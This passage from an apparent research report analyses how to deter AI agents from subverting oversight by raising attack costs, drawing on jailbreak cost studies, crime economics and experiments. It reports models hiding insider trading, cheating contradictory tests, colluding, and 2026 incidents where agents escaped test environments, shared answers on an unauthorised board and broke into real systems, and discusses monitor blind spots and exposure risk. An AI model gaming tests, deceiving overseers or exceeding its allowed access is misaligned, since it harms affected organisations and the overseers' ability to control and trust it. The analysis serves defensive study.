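| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after first stage of alignment training | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, after last stage | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3, same size, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

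Using a larger Qwen2.5 model multiplied the cost of the optimisation attack by 20, but that of the template attack by only 2.8. More training didn't always raise the cost. The template attack cost half as much against Tulu 3 after its last stage of training as after its first. Extra safety training somewhat raised the cost of attacking Qwen3 with templates or rewriting, but it made the optimisation attack easier. The cost of attacking that safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, so an average would hide the lowest costs.

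All these attacks take little computing time in absolute terms. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed at most ten hours on one graphics chip to run the optimisation attack on 200 requests, or about three minutes each. The faster attacks took less than twenty seconds. That wouldn't deter anyone who wanted the harmful content. The study is more useful for its comparisons, which show that a defence can look strong or weak depending on the attack used to test it.

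More computation also doesn't always raise the success rate. When the researchers optimised prompts on a small open model and used them against a larger one, the success rate levelled off at 15%. An attacker who used ten times as much computation on the same approach might not have succeeded any more often.

### Tokens and the barrier multiplier

Bilar proposes measuring an AI attacker's effort in tokens. Providers already count tokens and publish their prices, and a token count covers the whole operation, from looking for a flaw to exploiting it. Hours of human work are harder to record and compare.

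According to Bilar, security researchers have published almost no peer-reviewed figures for how much a defence multiplies an attacker's labour. They measure how much the defence slows the protected program, but describe only in words how it makes attacks harder. Bilar suggests running an AI attacker on the same tasks with and without the defence, keeping everything else the same, and reporting the ratio of tokens used. If a successful attack takes 2 million tokens without a second approval and 10 million with it, the multiplier is 5.

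A ratio of token counts is easier to trust than a single count, because many errors affect both counts and cancel out. If the test agent wastes half its tokens in both runs, the ratio is still 5. But the ratio may be different for a more capable agent that sees a way round the second approval that the test agent missed. If the developer changes the model between the two runs, the ratio will also partly reflect the difference between the models, since a large model does more computation per token. And if the agent never succeeds with the defence on, the developer can give only a lower bound on the ratio, based on how many tokens the agent used trying.

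### When one discovery pays for many attacks

The cost of one success still doesn't settle whether an attack is worthwhile, because an attacker may use the same discovery again. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give the value of an attack to a criminal who wants money as

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding and developing the exploit

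Suppose a criminal can make $1 from each user of a program, and a program with 10 million users costs $500,000 to break. The criminal's profit is $9.5 million. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, not a thousand times easier. If breaking it costs $50,000, the criminal loses $40,000. This is why attackers have mostly left small programs alone, even badly protected ones. If AI cuts that $50,000 to $500, the same attack makes a profit of $9,500, and the break-even point falls from 50,000 users to 500.

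Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to raise the profit from each victim. They used language models to search half a million company emails for passwords. The models found about twice as many as a conventional tool did, but the search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

The formula also applies to oversight if the number affected is taken to be the number of times an agent can use a method. A developer might use the same monitor in a thousand places, each time to guard something minor. Finding a way past it might cost more than any one of those things is worth, but much less than they are worth together. Schechter wrote in 2002 that a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100, but he added in a footnote that this fails if the attacker can spread the cost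 over ten or more thefts. Copies of an agent that can share a method with one another could spread its cost over many more uses.

### The cheapest route may be one nobody has tried

Deterrence requires a lower bound on what an attack would cost the agent. Every measurement so far gives only an upper bound, because it covers only routes that somebody has tried, and an untried route might cost less.

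A developer who had tested the two Qwen2.5 models only with optimisation would have concluded that the larger one was 20 times as expensive to attack. Templates were the cheapest of the three attacks on both models, so an attacker free to choose would have paid only 2.8 times as much. The barrier multiplier should therefore compare the cheapest route before with the cheapest route after:

M = (lowest cost with the barrier) / (lowest cost without it)

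Even 2.8 could be too high, because Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't tailor their attacks to the models' defences. They cite work by Nasr and others, who tailored attacks to twelve recently published defences and achieved success rates above 90%, compared with near zero in the original tests.

A developer can narrow the gap by testing many kinds of attack, paying outsiders to look for cheaper ones and assuming the real cost is some margin below the lowest result. Irregular recommends such a margin because real attackers may have better tools than evaluators. Nobody has a reliable way to choose its size. A tenfold margin would have been more than enough for many of the comparisons above, but it would not help against an attack that takes one query once somebody has thought of it.

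### Converting dollars into what the agent loses

Dollars are the right unit for a criminal who pays for the attack. But an AI agent usually runs on its operator's computers, so it may lose nothing it cares about in an attack that uses $5,000 of computation. The attack's cost, C, has to be in the same units as the agent's prize, so the developer must work out what the agent gives up by attacking.

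An agent that attempts subversion may lose opportunities if it has a fixed allowance of tokens or time, because whatever it uses on subversion can't go toward its other aims. It may also lose reward, such as a good rating or wider access, if its assigned work suffers. When the same hours would have gone into the assigned work, these are one loss, and the developer should count it once. An agent with no limit on its allowance and no drop in the quality of its work loses neither opportunities nor reward.

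Exposure is probably the largest cost for many agents. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled a thief who uses one secret exploit on victim after victim until the defenders notice and repair the flaw. They found that the exploit is worth

(expected loot per theft − expected punishment per theft) / chance that a theft exposes the exploit

If each theft brings in $10,000 after allowing for punishment, and has a 5% chance of exposing the method, the exploit is worth $200,000. Doubling the chance of exposure halves that, even though theft is no harder. Similarly, if an agent knows of a blind spot in its monitor that is worth 40 units to it, and each use carries a 5% risk of exposing the blind spot, each use loses the agent 2 units on average, however little computation it takes. The agent would do better to save the blind spot for something worth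 more than that.

For a rough conversion, suppose an attempt takes 100 tries at $50 each, and each try has a 0.2% chance of alerting an overseer. The chance of at least one alert is about 18%. If exposure would cost the agent 50 units, as failure did in the one-shot example, this risk costs it about 9. Suppose the tries also use up tokens that were worth 2 units to it for other purposes, and delay its assigned work enough to lose 1 unit of reward. C is then about 12. (A developer who has already counted exposure as a failed attempt, under s and L, should leave it out here.)

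If the price of computation halves, the bill falls to $2,500, but C stays at 12 as long as the agent's allowance and the monitoring don't change. If the agent becomes skilled enough to succeed in ten tries, C falls to about 1.3. For this agent, a barrier raises C a lot if it forces more tries or makes each try more noticeable, but only a little if it just makes each try use more computation.

The developer can also make it risky for the agent to spend the operator's money on an attack, by limiting spending on each task and investigating unusual bills. Spending $5,000 on a task that normally costs $20 should then expose the agent quickly, but the same $5,000 spread thinly across a company's million-dollar monthly bill may go unnoticed.

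## Checking that cost changes what attackers and AI agents do

A developer who has estimated what an attack would cost an agent still needs evidence that this cost changes what the agent does. The evidence is much better for people than for AI. People do respond to cost, but often by attacking something else.

### Hackers who keep using old methods

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes criminals who attack large numbers of ordinary computers. It assumes they are lazier than the attacker in the traditional model, who tries every possible attack. Writing an exploit for a new flaw has a high upfront cost, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. The old exploit earns less over time as people update their software, and the attacker pays for a new one only when that income has fallen far enough. The model predicts that attackers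 wait longer when the new exploit is expensive and switch sooner when it would open up many more computers.

The researchers tested this on records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They compiled 2.3 million pairs of attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second attack exploited the same flaw as the first. When the attacks were less than roughly 800 days apart, the second was more likely to exploit the old flaw than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% exploited the same flaw.

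Attackers also rarely exploited two flaws in the same version of a program, though the results for server software were mixed. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published code for one exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to write. The model would predict that attackers exploit both flaws in a case like this.

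Allodi and colleagues also estimated how the number of computers attacked varied with the gap between the two attacks and the difficulty of exploiting the second flaw:

ln(computers attacked) = a + b·(years between attacks) + c·(1 if the second flaw is easy to exploit) + other factors

With controls for the victims' location and habits, c was between −0.31 and −0.46, depending on the method, so attacks using an easy flaw hit 27% to 37% fewer computers. The researchers' explanation is that a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to recover its cost. The estimates of b imply that each extra year between attacks reduced the number of computers hit by 7% to 9%. But the equation explains only about 13% of the variation, and the long reuse of old exploits is more persuasive evidence for the model than these estimates.

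Another possible explanation for this reuse is that only a few people can write good exploits, and they are short of time rather than unwilling to work. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in the underground markets, but they can't rule it out. Their findings also don't cover spies who pursue a single valuable target. The data date from 2013 or earlier, long before AI could write exploits. In the model, an attacker has no reason to wait if a new exploit costs nothing.

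### Thieves who steal a different car

The European Union required all new cars sold from October 1998 to have an engine immobiliser, an electronic device that stops the engine from starting without the car's key. The rule applied to cars by year of manufacture, regardless of their risk of theft, so van Ours and Vollaard (2013) could separate the device's effect from other influences on car theft. *The Engine Immobilizer*, their paper, covers 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008.

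The engine immobiliser cut the theft rate of cars fitted with it by 72%. Once protected cars were on the market, the theft rate of older cars without the device rose by 26%, although this estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46%. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. It also estimates that preventing one theft meant fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total.

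The subtraction is only a rough guide, because the net effect depends on how many cars have the device. Suppose that thieves would otherwise steal both kinds of car at the same rate, and that a fraction f of cars are protected. Total thefts then fall by

0.72·f − 0.26·(1 − f)

That is 62% when 90% of cars are protected, but only 23% when half are. If fewer than about 27% are protected, total thefts rise. The 26% probably wouldn't stay constant as the share of protected cars changed, but the calculation shows how a developer who strengthens only a few channels could end up with more subversion.

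Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that car thieves had switched to motorcycles. Thieves also needed about ten years to find a way to disable the immobiliser.

Protecting some homes sometimes also protects those nearby. In the Netherlands, all homes built since 1999 must have burglary-proof windows and doors. According to van Ours and Vollaard's *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, the rule cut the yearly burglary rate in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%. Burglars also seemed to avoid older homes right beside the new ones, though the overall effect on older homes was unclear.

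After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes but carried out more kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. Enders and Sandler reported this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the substitution as one for one among attacks that are similarly hard to organise. If so, the detectors protected air passengers without reducing the total number of such attacks.

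Hsu and Apel (2015) caution in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* that displacement is far from inevitable and depends on the details of the crime. This may be partly because a thief who wants a fairly new car to sell can't take an old one instead, whereas a terrorist who wants hostages can take them almost anywhere. An AI agent that wants a particular result and doesn't mind how it gets it is probably more like the terrorist.

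### Fines and audits for AI models

In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage investments under pressure from a simulated boss. The model made an illegal trade on inside information, then hid its reasons from the boss. Strongly worded prohibitions made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) also varied the penalty. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. A regulation required the company to use environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. In some versions, the assistant was also told how likely an audit was and how large the fine would be. The small fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, and the large fine was $7,200 with a "likely" audit. The table shows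 what percentage of the time each model chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, small fine | Optional rule, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 91 |
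| Five other models | 100 | 100 | 68 to 100 |

Seven of the twelve models obeyed the firm rule less often when they learned of a small fine for breaking it. Simple deterrence can't explain this, because the fine makes breaking the rule less profitable. If an "unlikely" audit means a 20% chance, the expected fine is $480, which cuts the company's average saving from $2,400 to $1,920. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for being late. Similarly, a small penalty may weaken an AI agent's inhibition against breaking a rule by more than the expected loss deters it.

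The large fine didn't reliably restore obedience, but in the last column the assistant was also told that the rule was optional, so the effect of the fine can't be separated from the effect of the wording. The company would have paid the fine, so the model would have lost something only to the extent that it cared about the company's money.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) instead varied the chance of detection. They gave models 20 short programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so that a model could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the runs, they included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change. Five models did each task under six sets of conditions, for 600 runs in total.

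Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The auditor note had no statistically significant effect after Ozer and Nti corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. But they ran each model only 60 times with the note and 60 times without, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of less than about 20 percentage points in any one model.

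Ozer and Nti later added two more models. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, with or without the note, while Kimi K3 cheated in 95% of runs without it and 43% with it. So at least one model seems to respond strongly to the prospect of an audit, although this was an exploratory result. Telling the models that the specification took priority over the tests worked much better than the note. None of the seven cheated in any of 280 runs. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the user wanted, like much of the resistance to shutdown in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues.

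Two other papers also found weak effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that, in experiments on price collusion, telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly. One agent, which had only an implicit prompt to collude, colluded significantly more when told that its thoughts would be monitored. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which agents could punish one another for crimes. One agent received 54 of the 57 punishments and carried on, but its instructions had asked it to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. This is an extreme case because the penalties gave the agent what it wanted, so it is weak evidence about how other agents respond to punishment.

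None of these experiments clearly gave the model itself something to lose by misbehaving, so they don't show whether the prospect of a loss would make a model give up a forbidden attempt. They do show that models react to what they read about fines and audits, and that the reaction varies a lot from model to model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, some of them got out of their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or nearly three a minute, and Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared information through an unauthorised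 message board.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion to reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend). The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to join the message board.

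Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. The four incidents involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

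Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which settled on a harmful plan after about 70 actions and carried it out only after about 1,400. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

To find out what would have stopped Mythos 5, Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript with altered information. When it saw stronger evidence that the target was real just before committing to the plan, it acknowledged that possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. When told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, it did not use its original route in any run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to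 do the same thing.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so roughly 30% of the time.

### Indifferent to cost, or free to try?

An agent that keeps trying through thousands of failures might still be deterred by higher costs, because it may have lost nothing by failing. Suppose an agent gets credit for solving a task, loses nothing for a failed attempt, and can't solve the task honestly, so it gains nothing by complying. The attack cost, the loss from failure and the compliance value are then all zero, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Even if each action had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 17,600 independent actions would have about an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

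The message board fits this explanation, because agents used it mostly for tasks on which they had little to gain by complying. But tasks that nobody can solve also keep agents busy for longer, which gives them more time to find the board. Better evidence comes from what the agents did once they could cheat. According to Greenblatt, within four hours they had a method that worked on every task, but they then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer, which could deny them credit, to accept the results. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. They may have ignored the reviewers because being caught by a human had never led to a penalty.

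Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent's behaviour was somewhat cautious, and that every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud systems was simulated. The agent may have held back to avoid causing damage, or because broken systems were of no use to it.

Other evidence suggests that the models weren't weighing costs at all. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The instruction was equally clear and the possible consequences were the same, so an agent comparing payoffs should have behaved the same way in both cases. Momentum seems a better explanation. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded its models for probing their surroundings and that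 they did so more often as training went on, so they may have learned to probe as a habit.

The agents at Hugging Face probably persisted mostly because each try cost them nothing, while Mythos 5 seems to have acted partly out of momentum. Raising the cost of each try would help with the first cause but might not affect momentum. Even if the agents kept going only because their tries were free, a cost might not have stopped them.

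### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could test whether cost deters an agent by deducting points for each forbidden attempt. Suppose an agent works through a series of tasks in an isolated environment and keeps the points it earns. One task has no honest solution, but a forbidden route to the answer works 1% of the time and earns 100 points when it does, so each try gains one point on average before the deduction. An agent that weighs the deduction against this gain should keep trying if each try loses it half a point and stop if each loses it two, while an agent that ignores the deduction should try equally often in both cases.

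An agent might stop trying only because it takes the charge as a sign that its overseers disapprove, so the researchers should also vary the prize. If the answer is worth 400 points, each try is worth four points on average, and an agent that weighs the charge against that gain should keep trying at a charge of two points, while one that reads the charge as a prohibition should stop whatever the prize. If a charge works like the small fine in the purchasing experiment, agents should try more often at a charge of half a point than when the researchers mention no charge.

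This only works if the points matter to the agent. Researchers could check this first by selling it something permitted, such as hints, and seeing whether it buys fewer as the price rises. If it doesn't, the points don't matter to that agent, and researchers would learn nothing about deterrence from the main experiment. They could also add a second forbidden route with no charge and measure how many attempts move to it from the first.

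Such an experiment would need more runs than most have used so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misbehaviour from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 385 runs under each set of conditions. Testing four charges with each of two prizes would make eight sets, or about 3,100 runs. Ozer and Nti paid $20.56 for their last 240 runs of the original experiment, about nine cents each, so 3,100 runs at that price would cost less than $300. Agents that work for ten hours at a time would cost far more, but researchers could begin with short tasks.

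## Estimating how fast a barrier loses its value

A measurement of how much effort an attack takes holds only for the day of the test. To predict how long a barrier will deter an agent, a developer also has to estimate how fast the required effort is falling.

### How much time a multiplier buys

Suppose an attack costs C₀ today, and growing capability lowers the cost at a continuous yearly rate g. If nobody changes the barrier, the attack costs

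C(t) = C₀·e^(−gt)

after t years. The agent stays deterred until this falls to the critical cost C*, the most it would give up to succeed. That happens after ln(C₀/C*)/g years. If the developer adds a measure that multiplies the attack cost by M, the time becomes

t = ln(M·C₀/C*)/g = ln(C₀/C*)/g + ln(M)/g

The measure therefore delays the point when the attack becomes worthwhile by ln(M)/g years, whatever the attack cost before. Two tenfold measures together make the attack cost a hundred times as much, but the delay is only twice that of one. If the attack was already worthwhile when the developer acted, part of M is used up bringing the cost back to C*, and only the rest adds delay.

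In the opening example, the attack cost halved every year, so g = 0.69, and a measure that raised that cost tenfold would have added 3.3 years to the original nine months.

The formula treats C* as fixed. A more capable agent may also make better use of whatever it seizes, in which case C* rises while C falls. If C* grows at a yearly rate v, the developer should divide by g + v instead of g.

### The falling price of AI performance

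The general price of AI performance can stand in for the cost of an attack. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which makes g about 2.56. At that rate, falling costs cancel a tenfold barrier multiplier in 10.8 months, a hundredfold one in 21.5 and a thousandfold one in 32.3.

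The cost of attacking oversight may fall more slowly than Roodman's prices, which are for answering benchmark questions. A model that gets a question wrong can usually try again at no risk, whereas an agent that fails to get past a monitor may lose its chance. Developers also work hard to raise benchmark scores, so those skills may improve faster than skill at subversion. And some barriers don't depend on the agent's intelligence. For example, a 24-hour delay on large payments is just as long for a smarter agent.

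However, Roodman's prices are for scores that some model has already reached. They show how fast the price of an existing ability falls, but not when a model will first do something that no earlier model could do at any price. That date matters more for a barrier that has never been breached.

Even for benchmarks, how fast the cost falls depends a lot on what researchers measure. Tabarrok (2026) cites an example from Epoch in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving maths problems fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 benchmark but only 3.23-fold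 a year on AIME 2024.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year (g = 0.73), or roughly by half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used more tokens and this outweighed the lower price per token. The 0.73 figure is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training changed it by 0.49, two-thirds of its size.

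| What fell in price | Fall per year | g | Tenfold multiplier buys | Thousandfold multiplier buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPQA Diamond score (Tabarrok) | 80-fold or more | 4.4 | 6 months | 19 months |
| MATH 500 (*The Price of Progress*) | 24.5-fold | 3.2 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Five benchmarks (Roodman) | 13-fold | 2.56 | 11 months | 32 months |
| AIME 2024 (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.2-fold | 1.2 | 24 months | 71 months |
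| Quality-adjusted market price (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 0.73 | 38 months | 114 months |

Roodman's method is closer to the attacker's problem than Zhu's. An attacker looks for the cheapest model that can do the job, whatever the average market price, and can choose an older model over a newer one that uses more tokens. Still, by the rates in the table, a measure that raises the attacker's cost tenfold could last six months or three years. Anyone setting an expiry date should plan for one of the faster rates, since assuming too slow a rate would leave the barrier in place after it has stopped deterring attackers.

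### Cheaper computation and greater skill

An attack gets cheaper when computation gets cheaper, when models need less of it, or when they succeed more often. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computation. If they are comparing continuous rates, cheaper computation accounts for about 0.43 of the 2.56 annual rate of decline, or a 1.5-fold fall each year. The remaining 2.14, about 8.5-fold a year, would come mostly from better models and more efficient ways of running them.

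A criminal who pays for an attack benefits from both lower prices and greater skill. An agent that runs on its operator's computers gains mainly from greater skill, because the operator pays. For that agent the relevant rate is nearer 2.14, so a measure that makes an attack ten times as expensive offsets about 13 months of progress instead of 11. This small gain disappears if operators respond to lower prices by giving their agents bigger allowances.

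A barrier that can be defeated only by brute-force computation, such as guessing a long random key, lasts far longer. With g at 0.43, a tenfold increase in difficulty adds over five years.

Some barriers hold even when an attacker has a bigger budget. In the test that Bilar cites, a third of the software flaws stayed out of reach even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could spend over twenty times as much on each. Cheaper computation alone probably wouldn't change that, so an attacker would have to wait for a better model.

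Greater skill has the largest effect on attacks with many steps. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps in a row for an attack to succeed. With an 80% chance at each step, it succeeds about once in 87 tries. At 90% it succeeds about once in eight, and at 95% about once in three. The first halving of the failure rate at each step cuts the expected number of tries by a factor of more than ten, and the second by a factor of about three. The number of tries a long attack needs may therefore fall very steeply for a while and then level off, so a developer who measured g in one phase would badly misjudge it in the other.

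### Measuring the decay directly

A developer can avoid relying on benchmark prices by keeping an unchanged copy of the barrier and testing each new model against it. If an attack cost C₁ with one model and C₂ with another released t years later, then

g = ln(C₁/C₂)/t

Suppose each success costs $5,000 with a model released in January and $1,000 with one released in July. Then g is 3.2, which means the cost falls 25-fold a year. But if each of those costs could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, g could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.8, and a measure that raises the cost tenfold could last anywhere from just under six months to 17 months. The developer needs data from several models, and from several kinds of attack on each, before trusting the estimate. Recording tokens as well as dollars helps separate improvements in the models' skill from changes in token prices.

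For an AI under oversight, the cost of subverting a barrier falls in steps. A model does not become more capable while its weights stay the same, so much of the decline happens when the developer replaces it. If the developer does this every six months and attack costs follow Roodman's trend, each replacement cuts the cost by a factor of 3.6. The developer can choose when to replace the model and can test the new one against the existing barrier first.

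Attacks can still get easier between replacements. An agent may gain better tools, or find methods that other copies have written down, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. It may also get help from another model. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. An agent with internet access could therefore use a model nearly as capable as last year's best at very little cost.

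### When the cost drops suddenly

An exponential curve reasonably describes many small improvements, but it leaves out a sudden discovery that makes an attack easy. If such a discovery has a constant yearly rate h, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is e^(−ht), which doesn't depend on M. With an invented rate of h = 0.2, a thousandfold measure that should last 32 months on the smooth curve has a 42% chance of failing before then. A millionfold measure would last twice as long on the curve, but its yearly risk of sudden failure would be the same.

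Adding a barrier of a different kind can lower that risk, because the attacker then needs two discoveries. Adding more of the same kind, such as by doubling the length of every key, can't lower it, because security still depends entirely on the mathematics behind the keys.

People usually estimate h from how long a problem has resisted attack. In the Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch reproduces notes he wrote two years earlier on why he believed several computing problems were hard. His first reason each time was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method, which he said was worth noting but wasn't mathematical evidence. Those failures are even weaker evidence when a new kind of researcher starts trying, as AI models did in 2026.

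### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a standard assumption about computational difficulty that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. ETH held that every algorithm would still need exponential time, at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

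OpenAI's algorithm beats that bound for every c, once n is large enough. The exponent in its running time grows like n·log log n/√(log n), slightly slower than n, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered.

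The refutation didn't make any practical attack faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the better of the algorithm's two versions, the puzzle needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods practical solvers already use.

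Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for two other famous hard problems, Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman, and P versus NP remains open. Researchers had used ETH and SETH to prove that many other problems are hard. Those proofs no longer show that the problems are hard, but the problems may still be hard.

Suppose a developer had claimed in September 2026 that defeating a certain check meant solving a 3-SAT puzzle, and that by the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) this would take exponential time. ETH turned out to be false a month later, which undermined the argument but left the check exactly as hard to defeat as before. The claim was flawed from the start, because ETH never gave the number of steps needed for a puzzle of any particular size. A developer who wanted a work factor should have measured the best solvers on puzzles of the size in use, and treated ETH as a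 reason to expect no surprises.

### Weaknesses in working cryptography

Two months later the surprise did affect systems in use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and secures classified systems, announced with two other federal offices that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

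Nobody has said publicly which standards are affected. Neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the discoveries weaken the mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (CyberScoop, 2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he trusts. Neither claim has been confirmed.

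The companies were clearer that their discoveries don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. They also said the discoveries are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind several of those standards. Those papers describe quantum algorithms, but Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that they don't break lattice-based cryptography.

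If the weaknesses have always existed, attacking these systems always took less work than the published estimates suggested. Decades of failed public attempts had measured only the difficulty of the best known attack. The old work factor still holds for everyone who doesn't know the new method, until somebody else finds it or the companies lose control of it.

A barrier around a secret has to last as long as the secret matters, because an agent could copy a file it can't read yet and decrypt it later. Tsai quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information for this purpose. Strengthening the barrier later won't protect copies that have already been made.

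### Leaving time to replace a barrier

The official response was to speed up the replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness now depends more on being able to change algorithms quickly than on trusting any one of them.

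Speed has its own cost. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration is more expensive than a planned one and can take down important systems. A developer who wants to avoid rushing has to start early, while the attack still costs well over C*. If a replacement takes R years, the margin at the start must be at least

e^(gR)

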